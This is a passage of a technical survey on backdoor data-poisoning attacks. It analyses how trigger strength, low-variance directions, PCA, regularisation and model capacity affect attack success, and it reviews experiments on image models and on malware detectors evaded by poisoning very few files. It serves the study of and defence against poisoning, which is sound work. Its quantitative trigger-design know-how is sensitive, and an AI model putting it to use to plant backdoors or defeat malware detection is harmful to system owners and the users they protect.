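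An attacker can use one trigger strength in training and another afterwards, as in the blended attack on face recognition. A sticker on a real stop sign is limited in size, for example, but the attacker can make the trigger as strong as they like in the training images. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues, 2026) studies this choice for regularised linear models.

They assume two equally common classes, +1 and −1, whose inputs follow normal distributions around the averages $\mu$ and $-\mu$ with the same covariance matrix. The attacker takes a share $\phi$ of the training set, all from class −1, adds $\alpha v$ to each example and changes its label to +1. Here $v$ is a direction of length 1, so $\alpha$ is the strength of the trigger. The learner picks the weights $\theta$ that minimise

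$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(y_i\, x_i^T\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2$$

where $L$ is a convex loss, such as squared or logistic loss, and a larger $\lambda$ means stronger regularisation.

The model's *alignment* with the trigger, $h = v^T\theta$, is the amount by which one unit of trigger raises the score. For squared loss and a trigger nearly at right angles to the class difference, Flynn and colleagues find that on average

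$$h(\alpha) = \frac{A\alpha}{B + C\alpha^2}$$

where $A$, $B$ and $C$ are positive and don't depend on $\alpha$. Alignment rises until $\alpha = \sqrt{B/C}$ and then falls towards zero.

In the review classifier, a weak trigger leaves the poisoned examples looking like ordinary negative reviews with the wrong label, so the model learns little about the trigger. The model can easily fit a very strong trigger with a small weight. If every poisoned review contains "cobalt" ten times, the weight on that word can be so small that a single "cobalt" in a new review barely moves the score.

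The constants are simplest when there are far more examples than features, and the trigger and the class difference both lie along principal directions of the data. If the variances along these two directions are $s_v^2$ and $s_\mu^2$, let $a = \|\mu\|^2/(\lambda + s_\mu^2)$ and $b = 1/(\lambda + s_v^2)$. Then

$$A = \phi b\,(1 + 2(1-\phi)a), \quad B = 1 + a, \quad C = \phi b\,(1 + (1-\phi)a)$$

Lower variance along the trigger makes $b$ larger, which raises the alignment at every strength. Flynn and colleagues prove more generally that, for squared loss, the best trigger direction is the direction of least variance, which is the eigenvector of the covariance matrix with the smallest eigenvalue. Clean data does less to counteract the trigger in that direction.

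The table gives an illustration with $\phi = 5\%$, $\lambda = 0.1$, $\|\mu\| = 1$ and $s_\mu^2 = 0.9$.

| Trigger strength in training | Alignment if variance along the trigger is 0.9 | Alignment if it is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| 20 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

In the low-variance direction, the peak is more than twice as high, and the attacker reaches it with a trigger less than half as strong. Alignment alone does not flip a typical example, because the trigger also has to outweigh the evidence for the true class. Near the two peaks, flipping half of the examples takes a test-time trigger of length 1.3 in the low-variance direction and 2.9 in the other. Neither trigger is subtle, since the class averages are only 2 apart.

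Wang and colleagues found that longer triggers work better. This is consistent with the peak because they use the same trigger in training and at test time, so the shift in the score is $\alpha h(\alpha) = A\alpha^2/(B + C\alpha^2)$, which never falls as $\alpha$ grows. Granziol and Flynn (2025), in *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning*, had found the same pattern in a simpler linear model. With a poisoning rate $\theta$ and almost no regularisation, a triggered input scores $2\alpha^2\theta/(1+\alpha^2\theta)$ on average, which rises steadily towards 2 as $\alpha$ grows.

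### The tests on CIFAR-10

Flynn and colleagues checked their results on CIFAR-10 photos of airplanes and automobiles, using about 9,600 training images of 3,072 numbers each. They added a 2 × 2 patch to the top left corner of airplane photos and labelled those photos as automobiles, at a poisoning rate of 5%. They tried 20 trigger strengths between 0 and 1.5 in training but always tested at 0.5, which changes each of the 12 affected numbers by about 14% of full brightness. They averaged the results over 25 runs.

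For both logistic regression and ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, attack success rose to a peak and then declined. Another experiment tested triggers on the ResNet along 20 principal directions of the data, all with strength 0.5 in training and testing, and the attack worked best in the low-variance directions. This is a useful check because the proofs cover only linear models and normally distributed data. But the experiment involves a single pair of classes, and a trigger along a principal direction changes the whole image, while a sticker changes only part of it.

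In both models, clean accuracy also rose with the strength of the training trigger. A strong trigger makes the poisoned examples easy to fit, so they distort the rest of the model less. In the linear case, this affects accuracy only because the training set is limited and leaves random noise in the weights. With 0.32 features per example, this noise accounted for about 20% of the variance in the logistic model's output. An attacker who makes the training trigger too strong may therefore get a weaker backdoor that is harder to notice from clean accuracy.

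### Is high dimension necessary?

The peak occurs whether or not there are more features than examples. Flynn and colleagues computed the alignment at 0.20, 0.50, 1.05 and 1.10 features per example and found a peak each time. They also prove that a peak exists when the number of examples is effectively unlimited. The proof holds with as few as two features if the trigger is at right angles to the class difference and to the other directions that the covariance matrix mixes with that difference.

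In these models, alignment is positive even when clean data varies in every direction, so trigger-based poisoning doesn't strictly require unused dimensions or a large number of features. This is consistent with Manoj and Blum, whose attacker must leave clean accuracy essentially perfect, but it counts against the stronger claim that such poisoning is only a problem in high dimensions.

High dimension still helps the attacker. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular, so nearly any trigger patch will have little overlap with the difference between the classes. With ten features, the attacker has to choose the trigger more carefully, and there may be no direction in which the data has very low variance.

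Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, calculate the price of a high-variance direction more directly. They also assume normally distributed classes, and the number of dimensions enters their formulas only through the sizes and angles of a few vectors. For a trigger along a principal direction at right angles to the class difference, the required strength is proportional to the standard deviation in that direction. (Their text describes high-variance directions as the cheap ones, but their formula implies the opposite.)

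The required trigger strength also depends on the type of model. Seddik and Seddik compare a linear model with a single neuron that also has a squared term pointing along the trigger. If an attacker poisons a share $\pi$ of one class, the required strength grows like $\pi^{-1/2}$ for the linear model and $\pi^{-1/4}$ for the neuron. With a hundred times fewer poisoned examples, the linear model needs a trigger ten times as strong, and the neuron needs one about three times as strong. When clean accuracy is 93% and $\pi$ is 1%, their approximation puts the strength needed for 90% attack success at about 25 standard deviations for the linear model and 6 for the neuron. A trigger of 25 standard deviations has length 2.5 if the standard deviation is 0.1 and length 25 if it is 1.

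The neuron has an unrealistic advantage here because its squared term points in the right direction from the start. When Seddik and Seddik trained that direction too, its overlap with the trigger reached 60% to 95% of the best possible value.

### What principal component analysis removes

After PCA, the classifier receives only an input's coordinates along the retained directions. If a trigger is at right angles to all of them, adding it doesn't change these coordinates, so the classifier cannot react to it, just as the spam filter cannot react to a word it has dropped.

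An attacker who knows this can choose a retained direction instead, but will need a stronger trigger. Suppose the lowest variance in the original data is 0.01 and PCA discards everything below 0.05. The lowest-variance direction that remains has a standard deviation $\sqrt{5}$ times as large, so by Seddik and Seddik's formula the trigger must be about 2.2 times as strong, which is a real but hardly prohibitive increase. If PCA keeps only a handful of directions with large variances, the trigger must be much stronger, and the attacker may find no direction that avoids the class difference.

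Seddik and Seddik ran their experiments with the trigger in the direction of greatest variance, which PCA would keep first. For the MNIST digits 3 and 8, with 1% of one class poisoned and a trigger of strength 1, the attack succeeded 97% of the time on the neuron and 15% of the time on the linear model. They drew the data from normal distributions fitted to the digits, so this is weaker evidence than an attack on real images.

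PCA also depends on how the features are scaled. Rare words vary little in raw counts, so PCA tends to give them little weight. If the owner first rescales every count to a variance of 1, rare words no longer have lower variance than common ones, and a trigger word is more likely to survive the projection.

### Poisoned examples add variance

So far we have assumed that the retained directions are fixed. But if the owner runs PCA on the poisoned data, the trigger adds variance along its own direction, which may lift that direction above the cutoff.

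Suppose clean data has variance $\sigma^2$ along the trigger, and the attacker adds a trigger of strength $\alpha$ to a share $\phi$ of the training set. If the choice of examples is independent of the data, the variance becomes

$$\sigma^2 + \phi(1-\phi)\alpha^2$$

The second term is the variance of a quantity that equals $\alpha$ with probability $\phi$ and zero otherwise. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018) gives a more general formula for any mixture of clean and poisoned data, in which the difference between the two group averages adds variance in the same way. PCA keeps the direction if its total variance exceeds the smallest retained eigenvalue, which is the variance of the last direction kept.

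The table works this out for $\sigma^2 = 0.01$ and a cutoff of 0.05. The numbers are illustrative and don't come from an experiment.

| Poisoning rate | Trigger strength | Variance along the trigger | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3 | 0.099 | Kept |
| 0.1% | 3 | 0.019 | Dropped |
| 1% | 1 | 0.020 | Dropped |
| 0.1% | 7 | 0.059 | Kept |

At strength 3, PCA keeps the trigger once the poisoning rate passes about 0.45%, which is about 45 examples in a dataset of 10,000 and 4,500 in a dataset of a million. The number of poisoned examples needed to get a new direction through PCA therefore grows with the dataset, unless the attacker uses a stronger trigger. In the linear theorems and the AISI experiment on language models, the number needed didn't grow with the dataset.

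Strengthening the trigger in training can weaken the attack if the attacker can't also use the stronger trigger at test time. With a poisoning rate of 1%, little regularisation and many more examples than features, the formula from Flynn and colleagues gives a best training strength of about 1. PCA drops the trigger at that strength. At a strength just above 2, PCA keeps the trigger, and alignment is about 80% of its peak value. At strength 3, alignment is about 60% of its peak. So in this example PCA weakens the attack but doesn't stop it.

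The extra variance might also expose the attack. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* proves that a large enough difference between the clean and poisoned groups largely determines the direction of greatest variance, where a defender can search for outliers. With 1% poisoning and strength 3, the proof requires a variance of at most 0.015 in every direction within each group. The retained directions in the example have a variance of at least 0.05, so the guarantee doesn't apply. PCA can keep a trigger that is far from being the most prominent direction in the data.

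The calculation leaves out several things:

- An owner who runs PCA on older, trusted data never counts the poisoned examples, so the cutoff stays where it was.
- Many pipelines keep a fixed number of directions. A new one then pushes out the weakest of the old ones, which may cost some clean accuracy.
- Attackers often poison only one class, as in the set-up of Flynn and colleagues. The trigger is then correlated with the class difference, and the principal directions tilt slightly.
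- With few examples per feature, the estimated directions are noisy, and PCA may recover only part of the trigger's direction even if its variance is above the cutoff.

A real trigger rarely lies along a single principal direction. A patch in the corner of a photo combines many of them, and PCA may keep some and discard the rest. If the retained directions account for 20% of the trigger's squared length, the projected trigger has $\sqrt{0.2}$, or about 45%, of its original length. A trigger of length 3 then reaches the classifier with a length of about 1.3, even if the poisoned examples add too little variance to change which directions PCA keeps.

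## Images after dimension reduction or strong regularisation

Experiments on real images only partly support the idea that reducing the data's dimensions protects a model. A patch of a few pixels can still create a backdoor after a neural network has compressed each image to two numbers, and a model that reads every pixel can resist a backdoor if strong regularisation keeps it simple.

### Images reduced to two numbers

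In *Backdoors on Manifold Learning*, Kreza, Koffas and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers on MNIST and CIFAR-10 images compressed by manifold learning, a form of dimension reduction that, unlike PCA, can follow curved shapes in the data. They compressed the images with an *autoencoder* or with *UMAP*. An autoencoder is a neural network that reduces an image to a few numbers and learns to rebuild the image from them. UMAP places similar images close together in a space with fewer dimensions.

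The trigger was a small patch of pixels, as in *BadNets*. These are the results with two features per image:

| Images and method | Accuracy without poisoning | Poisoning rate | Attack success, dirty-label | Attack success, clean-label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, autoencoder | 95% | 5% | 99% | 50% |
| MNIST, UMAP | 96% | 10% | 75% | About 1% |
| CIFAR-10, autoencoder | 50% | 5% | Up to 96% | 70% |

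With the autoencoder on MNIST, poisoning 0.5% of the images with a 2 × 2 patch was enough for a success rate of nearly 95%. UMAP was harder to attack, and reaching 80% took a 4 × 4 patch on 12% of the images. UMAP couldn't separate the CIFAR-10 classes well enough to give a useful classifier.

Reduction also lowered accuracy a lot. The MNIST classifiers misclassified 4% to 5% of clean digits, compared with 0.5% for the unpoisoned network in *BadNets*. On CIFAR-10, where ordinary convolutional networks get more than 90% of images right, the classifier with two features got half wrong. If its errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, each class would receive less than 6% of the images, so a success rate of 96% can't be due to chance.

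Keeping 128 features instead of two raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 68% and made the attack easier. With two features, the attack worked less well when the target class was "bird" or "frog", but with 128 its success rate passed 80% on both, using a 3 × 3 patch on 2% of the images. Fewer dimensions therefore gave some protection here, but with a loss of accuracy that few owners would accept.

A backdoor can fit into two dimensions because clean digits form clusters on the map with gaps between them, and a flexible classifier can assign any label to a gap. With UMAP, the poisoned digits from several classes formed separate clusters beside or around the clean ones. This resembles Manoj and Blum's example of a flexible classifier with a single input.

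The autoencoder and UMAP both learned from the poisoned images, so they could adapt to the patch. *ORAN-DEFEND* (2026) shows how much this can matter, though it tested PCA on measurements from mobile phone networks rather than images. When PCA learned from clean data, it recovered 99.9% of the performance under one attack. When 10% of the data came from the attacker, recovery fell to zero because PCA had kept the trigger's directions. Even with clean data, projection alone was not enough against three of the four families of attacks.

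### A backdoor aligned with principal components

*BadRSSD* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts a backdoor into a *diffusion model*, which learns to produce images by removing noise. The model divides an image into patches of 768 numbers each and uses principal component analysis (PCA) to reduce each patch to 48 numbers. The attacker wants the model to turn any image with a square of noise in one corner into a chosen picture, such as a cartoon girl.

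Training pulls the principal components of each poisoned image towards those of the chosen picture. With 5% of the images poisoned, the attack succeeded 87% to 95% of the time, depending on the dataset. In the setting used for this test, removing the part of the training objective that aligns the components lowered success from 94.67% to 62.18%. Principal components can therefore carry a backdoor, which counts against the idea that a reduced space is safe in itself.

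*BadRSSD* is a weak counterexample for data poisoning, however, because the attacker trains the model, chooses its objective and then publishes it for others to download. According to the paper's supplement, triggered images also go through the alignment step when the attacker uses the backdoor. Some of the attacker's chosen picture may therefore come from the altered input rather than from anything the model learned. The reduced space isn't small either. The generator still works with 12,288 numbers for a 256 × 256 image, 48 for each of its 256 patches.

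### Shrinking the picture

Lowering an image's resolution is a simpler way to reduce its dimension, and it might erase small trigger patches. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *HarmQ* on quantum neural networks, small models designed for quantum computers, which they simulated on ordinary computers. They used only the MNIST digits 0 to 3, which they shrank from 28 × 28 to 16 × 16 pixels because the networks could take only 256 inputs.

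A patch trigger succeeded 2.77% of the time. Clean accuracy was about 93%, and ordinary errors would send roughly 2% to 3% of the other digits to the target class even without the patch, so the patch apparently had no effect. A trigger designed for shrunken images succeeded 99.93% of the time on the same network, with the same clean accuracy.

The successful trigger adds a wave to the whole image. The attacker lays a coarse grid over the image, numbers its $N$ cells row by row from $p = 0$, and changes the brightness in cell $p$ by

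$$\delta_p = A \sin\left(\frac{2\pi f p}{N}\right)$$

where $A$ is the strength and $f$ is the number of waves. Every pixel in a cell changes by the same amount, so averaging pixels within a cell leaves the change intact. With $f = 1$, the trigger brightens the top half of the image and darkens the bottom half. It worked with three methods of shrinking.

Even a 2 × 2 grid, which brightens one quarter of the image and darkens another, succeeded 82% of the time on MNIST, compared with 92% for a 4 × 4 grid and over 99% for finer ones. An attacker who expects low resolution can therefore use a trigger that survives almost any amount of shrinking. The trigger is conspicuous, though, because the experimenters used $A = 0.5$, which is half of full brightness if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

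Zhang and colleagues offer two explanations for the patch's failure: shrinking the image washes it out, and the network is too limited to learn it. The second seems to matter more, unless the patch was tiny. Each pixel in the smaller image covers 1.75 × 1.75 original pixels, so averaging would cut a single bright pixel in the corner to about a third of its brightness, but a 3 × 3 patch would still fill the new corner pixel completely. Kreza and colleagues' classifiers learned even smaller patches after a much greater reduction. Training an ordinary network on the same 16 × 16 digits would help separate the two explanations.

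Small triggers can also affect quantum networks. *QSentry* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) illustrates its attack with a small square in the corner of a digit, and reports that a quantum network's outputs for triggered digits were clearly separated from those for clean ones.

### Restricting the model instead of the data

In *Backdoor Learning Curves*, Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) varied the model rather than the images. They trained linear classifiers and a kernel machine, which can draw curved boundaries, to tell two classes apart. The pairs included the digits 7 and 1, airplanes and frogs from CIFAR-10, and tench (a fish) and trucks from Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Each pair had 1,500 training images.

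The digit classifiers received raw pixels, and the others received features from AlexNet, an older pre-trained image network. The triggers were 3 × 3 patches for digits, 8 × 8 patches for CIFAR-10 and patterns over the whole image for Imagenette. The attacker wanted triggered images from each class to be classified as the other. Each class needed its own trigger, because adding a given trigger always moves a linear model's score in the same direction.

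To see how readily a model learns a backdoor, Cinà and colleagues introduce the poisoned examples gradually. The learner picks the weights $w$ that minimise

$$L_{\text{clean}}(w) + \beta L_{\text{poison}}(w) + \lambda\,\Omega(w)$$

The last term is the usual regularisation penalty. The poisoned examples have no weight in training at $\beta = 0$ and full weight at $\beta = 1$. The *backdoor learning curve* plots the loss on triggered test images against $\beta$. A low loss means the model gives the attacker's answer, so a model whose curve drops at small $\beta$ is easy to attack.

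The *backdoor learning slope* measures the drop at the very start of the curve:

$$\theta = -\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\left(\frac{dL_{\text{test}}}{d\beta}\right), \qquad \frac{dL_{\text{test}}}{d\beta} = -g_{\text{test}}^T H^{-1} g_{\text{poison}}$$

Here $g_{\text{test}}$ and $g_{\text{poison}}$ are the gradients of the loss on triggered test images and on poisoned training images, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the whole training objective, all evaluated at $\beta = 0$. A value of $\theta$ near 1 means the model learns the backdoor quickly, and a value near 0 means it hardly learns it. For linear models and kernel machines, the owner can calculate the slope without retraining on poisoned data for every setting.

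The formula also shows how regularisation helps. With squared loss and the penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$, a principal direction with variance $s^2$ contributes to the slope in proportion to $1/(s^2 + \lambda)$. Raising $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 1 divides this factor by about 9 if the variance is 0.01, but only by about 1.8 if it is 1. Strong regularisation therefore slows the learning of triggers most when they lie in low-variance directions. Flynn and colleagues found these triggers to be the most damaging, and PCA discards the directions they lie in.

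In the experiments, the curves fell faster with weaker regularisation, more poisoned examples and larger or more visible triggers. Cinà and colleagues also found a range of settings in which clean accuracy stays high but the backdoor fails. For the kernel machine, this range combined strong regularisation with a smooth boundary. (One sentence in the paper places the range at weak regularisation for linear classifiers, but the learning curves and the paper's conclusions point to strong regularisation.)

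The range exists because a classifier needs extra complexity to learn the trigger. As the linear classifiers learned the backdoor, their weights grew, and in the digit example they became large in the corner with the patch. A strong penalty prevents this growth but still lets the classifier learn an easy task such as telling a 7 from a 1. However, the range narrowed when the patch was twice as wide or the Imagenette pattern was more visible, and an owner who chooses $\lambda$ doesn't know how strong the attacker's trigger will be.

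Cinà and colleagues also fine-tuned two pre-trained networks, ResNet-18 and the larger ResNet-50, on all ten classes of Imagenette. The table gives attack success. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

| Poisoning rate | Epochs | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 42% | 72% |
| 5% | 50 | 53% | 81% |
| 15% | 10 | 88% | 94% |
| 15% | 50 | 89% | 95% |

Clean accuracy was between 96% and 99% throughout. At a poisoning rate of 5%, the larger network was much more vulnerable to the same trigger on the same images, so model complexity can explain the difference but the number of input dimensions can't. *SoK* (2023), a comparison of backdoor triggers for image classifiers, also found that models with more capacity were more vulnerable. The slope is less informative for these networks, because at 5% and 10 epochs it was above 0.99 for both, although their attack success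 differed by 30 percentage points.

Complexity and dimension are hard to separate in a linear model because each extra feature adds a weight. Removing features and raising the regularisation penalty both restrict what the model can learn. A deep network can have millions of weights even when its input is very small, so reducing the input may restrict it much less. This may be why the classifiers with two features were still so easy to attack.

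### Changing only the number of dimensions

Cinà and colleagues left the effect of dimension to later work. *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (2024) varies dimension directly, but for a different attack. In one experiment, the researchers trained ResNet-18 on pictures of dogs and churches at 64 × 64, 128 × 128 and 320 × 320 pixels. As the resolution rose, the number of input values per picture grew 25-fold, the estimated intrinsic dimension stayed almost constant, and the models became more vulnerable. Adding a border of grey pixels to small pictures of clothing had a similar effect.

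These models were trained on clean data, though, and the attacker caused errors by making small changes to test images. The result fits the view that unused dimensions help an attacker, but resolution might have a different effect on a backdoor planted during training.

*The poison of dimensionality* (Hoang, 2024) studies poisoned training data without a trigger. The attacker wants to steer the whole model towards weights of their choice. If a linear or logistic regression has no defence and the attacker can choose any input, one poisoned example is enough, whatever the number of dimensions. Hoang therefore studies models with a defence. Ordinary training repeatedly adjusts the model's weights using the average of the gradients from all examples. One defence, the *clipped mean*, shortens any gradient above a set length before averaging, so no single example can dominate.

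Suppose there are $H$ honest examples, $P$ poisoned ones and $D$ parameters, and the defence clips gradients to length 1. In high dimensions, the honest gradients point in nearly random directions and largely cancel out. Hoang proves that their clipped sum is very likely to have a length of at most $13H/\sqrt{D}$. The poisoned gradients can all point the same way, so their sum can have length $P$. The attacker can cancel the honest examples if $P \ge 13H/\sqrt{D}$, which is the same as

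$$D \ge \frac{169H^2}{P^2}$$

The attacker can then make any chosen set of weights a *stationary point*, meaning that training stops if it reaches those weights. The same bound holds for the geometric median, another defence.

With 100 honest examples for every poisoned one, the threshold is about 1.7 million parameters. A linear model on the 150,528 values of an ImageNet photo or on 20,000 word counts falls well below it. With 500 features, the formula would require 58 poisoned examples for every 100 honest ones, but the theorem doesn't cover models with fewer than 1,024 parameters.

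A model below the threshold may still be vulnerable, because the theorem's condition is sufficient but not necessary for an attack. In one of Hoang's simulations, 2 poisoned examples among 5,002 seriously damaged a linear regression with a different defence. The theorem also assumes that honest inputs spread evenly in all directions, which real images don't do, and that $H$ is at least $6{,}272\,D\ln D$. For a model with 1.7 million parameters, that is about 150 billion honest examples, although Hoang notes that a variant of the proof can relax this condition if there are enough poisoned examples.

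Hoang then tested dimension reduction on MNIST and FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing images, by replacing each image's 784 pixels with $d$ random features and training a linear classifier on them. The defence was a trimmed mean, which discards the most extreme gradient values before averaging. With poisoning, the loss on clean images first fell as $d$ grew, because the model could learn more, and then rose, because the attacker had more dimensions to exploit. The models with the largest $d$ did very badly even though at most about 1% of the data was poisoned.

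An owner who expects poisoning might therefore do better with fewer features. In Hoang's simulations on artificial data, the best number of features fell as the amount of poison rose. With too few features, however, the model lacks information it needs for clean images. Hoang measures this harm as loss, so it doesn't translate directly into percentage points of accuracy.

The experiments probably overstate the danger from poisoned images, because Hoang's attacker changed the gradients directly, without having to find images that would produce them. The random features in this experiment always lie between 0 and 1, which limits the gradients that a real image can produce. A plain linear or logistic regression with unrestricted inputs has no such limit.

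## Malware detectors built on hand-chosen features

Antivirus companies train many of their malware detectors on features chosen by experts, such as a file's size, the number of sections it contains or the permissions an app requests. *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020; presented at USENIX Security 2021) was the first thorough test of trigger-based poisoning on such models. The detectors tested had between 135 and about 545,000 features. The results show whether the attack works on data other than images, but most of them are weaker evidence about whether it works in low dimensions.

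### Labels the attacker doesn't choose

Security companies get much of their training data from platforms where anyone can submit a file. A pool of antivirus engines labels these files, so an attacker can't simply submit malware labelled "harmless".

The attack therefore has to be clean-label, and the attacker adds the trigger to harmless programs first and to malware later. This is harder than dirty-label poisoning because a harmless program usually has many other features that mark it as harmless, so the detector can classify it correctly while learning little about the trigger.

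Attackers can sometimes influence labels, though. Lan, Demetrio and colleagues (*Trust Under Siege*, 2025) and Yang, Wang and colleagues (*Weaponizing Ground Truth*, 2026) found that small changes to a file can make antivirus engines mislabel it.

### How importance scores guide the trigger

Severi and colleagues chose their triggers with SHAP, a method for explaining a model's predictions. SHAP splits the model's raw score for a file into a contribution $\phi_j$ from each feature $j$:

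$$\text{score} = \phi_0 + \sum_j \phi_j$$

A positive contribution pushes the score towards "malware" and a negative one towards "harmless". Adding up the contributions over many files shows which features the model relies on most.

They used this information to build two types of trigger. An *independent* trigger takes the most important features and sets each to a value that is rare or gives little evidence for either class. Once the trigger has three or four features, no real file matches it. A *combined* trigger uses values that often occur together in harmless files. Hundreds or thousands of real files can match such a trigger, even if it has 32 features.

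### Results on Windows files

The main tests used EMBER, a public dataset that describes each Windows program by 2,351 features. The training set had 600,000 labelled programs, half of them malware. One detector was a LightGBM model that added up the outputs of 100 decision trees, and the other was a four-layer neural network.

The table shows how much of the triggered malware the poisoned detectors still caught at a 1% poisoning rate, counting only malware that the clean detector had caught. Lower numbers mean a stronger attack. The independent triggers in the table use values that give little evidence for either class.

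| Features in the trigger | Trees, independent | Trees, combined | Network, independent | Network, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40% | 54% | – | – |
| 8 | 3% | 24% | – | – |
| 16 | 0.02% | 0.06% | 37% | 11% |
| 32 | – | – | 20% | 5% |
| 128 | – | – | 1.7% | 0.8% |

With the tree model, changing 8 of the 2,351 features cut detection below 3%. Even at a poisoning rate of 0.25%, the same kind of trigger cut detection to 31%. The tree model's accuracy on clean files changed by less than 0.1 percentage points on average. An attacker who designed the trigger using only a fifth of the training data did almost as well.

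The neural network was harder to attack and required larger triggers. Adding more poison didn't always strengthen the attack. With a 16-feature independent trigger, detection rose from 21% at a poisoning rate of 0.5% to 54% at 2%. *Sparsity Brings Vulnerabilities* (Tian, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) offers a possible explanation. In its experiments, adding many poisoned files that otherwise looked typically harmless weakened the backdoor, because the network could classify those files without the trigger.

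The results for combined triggers also need to be compared with the triggers' effect on an unpoisoned model. Tian and colleagues rebuilt the triggers for a similar network and found that a 16-feature combined trigger cut detection to 19% without poisoning. Its values are typical of harmless files, so adding them makes malware look more harmless. Poisoning may therefore account for only part of the drop to 11% in the table. The independent triggers had no effect on the Windows network without poisoning, so their success is better evidence of a backdoor.

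### Changing a list of numbers and changing a working file

In these tests, the experimenters edited feature vectors directly. A real attacker has to produce a program that has the right feature values and still runs. Malware must also remain harmful, and harmless programs must still be labeled "harmless".

Most EMBER features are difficult to control because they come from hashing. A program can contain any number of different strings, for example, so a hash function assigns each string to one of a fixed number of buckets, and each feature is the count for one bucket. To set a particular count, the attacker would have to work backwards from the bucket to a suitable string, which Severi and colleagues considered extremely difficult. They excluded all hashed features without trying to attack them, so the resistance of these features is an assumption.

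That left 35 features, some of which depend on each other. For example, adding a writable section to a program also raises its total number of sections. After removing such conflicts, Severi and colleagues had 17 features they could set in almost any program.

With only these features, attacks at a poisoning rate of 1% were much weaker. Independent triggers cut the tree model's detection to between 56% and 59%, and the combined trigger cut it to 83%. The tree model was no longer always the easier target, since an independent trigger made of rare values left detection at 59% for the tree model but 41% for the network. Doubling the poisoning rate made the attack on the tree model about as strong as it had been with all features available to the attacker. The detector still used all 2,351 features, so this experiment doesn't show how well the attack works on a model with fewer features.

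When the attacker also lacked access to the model and most of its training data, a combined trigger made from the 17 features lowered the tree model's detection by about 11 percentage points at a 1% poisoning rate and about 40 at 4%. These results are probably a better guide to the practical danger than the 3% figure, although a more skilled attacker might control more features.

Severi and colleagues also put triggers into real programs and ran them in a sandbox, an isolated environment for observing software. They could add the trigger for the tree model to 75 of 100 harmless programs, and all 75 still behaved harmlessly. Of 100 malicious programs, 93 behaved maliciously before the change, and 47 still did with the trigger added. Most of the programs that they couldn't add a trigger to were already larger than the file size it required. Two antivirus engines gave every harmless program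 with a trigger the same label as before.

Tian and colleagues had more success with a trigger that didn't inflate programs to a set size. About 85% of their 200 altered Windows programs still worked, as did all 200 of their altered Android apps. Other researchers still regard turning feature values into changes to real files as a major obstacle. *Jigsaw Puzzle* (2022) argues that most existing backdoor attacks can't be applied to malware detectors, partly because they were designed for images and partly because their triggers are hard to build into working files. *RAMP* (Xin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) warns that triggers designed as feature values may become less effective in executable programs.

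### PDFs and Android apps

Severi and colleagues also attacked a PDF detector with 135 features, far fewer than EMBER's 2,351 but more than the few dozen columns of many ordinary tables. The detector was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, and the dataset had 10,000 files. A combined trigger of 30 features cut detection to 21.09% on average at a poisoning rate of 1.5%. At lower rates, the results varied a lot between runs. The trigger covered more than a fifth of the detector's features, so the attacker had far more control than with 8 of EMBER's features.

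The Android dataset had about 129,000 apps and over 545,000 yes-or-no features, such as whether an app requests a certain permission. The detector was a linear support vector machine, a classifier that gives each feature a weight. To keep the apps working, the experimenters only added hardware requirements and permissions. At a poisoning rate of 2%, a 30-feature combined trigger cut detection to 42.9%.

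The attack was weaker on the Android detector than on the PDF detector, although the Android detector had about 4,000 times as many features. The classifiers, datasets and restrictions on the attacker also differed, so this doesn't show that extra features protect a model. Both experiments used combined triggers, which can hide some malware even without poisoning, so the backdoor may not have caused the whole drop in detection.

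In the Android experiment, feature selection was used to design the trigger, but the detector under attack was trained on all 545,000 features. Calculating SHAP values for that many mostly empty features was impractical, so the experimenters first selected 991 of them with L1 regularisation, a penalty that pushes most of a model's weights to exactly zero. They trained a substitute model on those 991 features and used it to design the trigger. Then they added the trigger to the original data and trained the detector on the full feature set. If the detector had used only the same 991 features, its inputs would still have included the trigger, but the experiment doesn't show whether that smaller detector would have learned the backdoor.

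### Values that almost no file uses

Tian and colleagues argue that malware detectors are vulnerable because many of their features have huge ranges that real files barely use. For example, a feature might range from 0 to 65,535 while nearly all files have values below 100. The detector can assign almost any label to the empty part of the range without making errors on clean files.

To find such features, they divide a feature's range into five equal parts and calculate the *variation ratio*:

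$$\mathrm{VR} = 1 - \frac{f_m}{N}$$

where $N$ is the number of files and $f_m$ is the number in the fullest part. If 9,800 of 10,000 files fall in the same part, the ratio is 0.02 and the other four parts contain only 200 files between them. The trigger uses features with a low ratio and gives each one a rare value from its emptiest part. The attacker then adds it to harmless programs that are unusual for their class, since the detector can't easily classify these correctly from their other features.

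This attack needed very few poisoned programs. On a neural network trained on EMBER, putting a 4-feature trigger in 30 harmless programs, or 0.01% of them, cut detection of triggered malware from 100% to 0.2%. With the same 30 programs, independent triggers like those Severi and colleagues used left detection at 49% to 60%. When Tian and colleagues used only 16 features that an attacker could set in real programs, and designed the trigger on separate data, 30 poisoned programs still cut detection to 0.02%. In another test, one poisoned program reduced detection to zero, much as one example was enough in the linear models of Peinemann and colleagues.

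The attack worked much less well against LightGBM when it was designed on a neural network, even with thousands of poisoned programs. A likely reason is that a more extreme feature value can have a larger effect in a neural network, while a decision tree treats all values beyond its last threshold alike.

### A detector that uses only selected features

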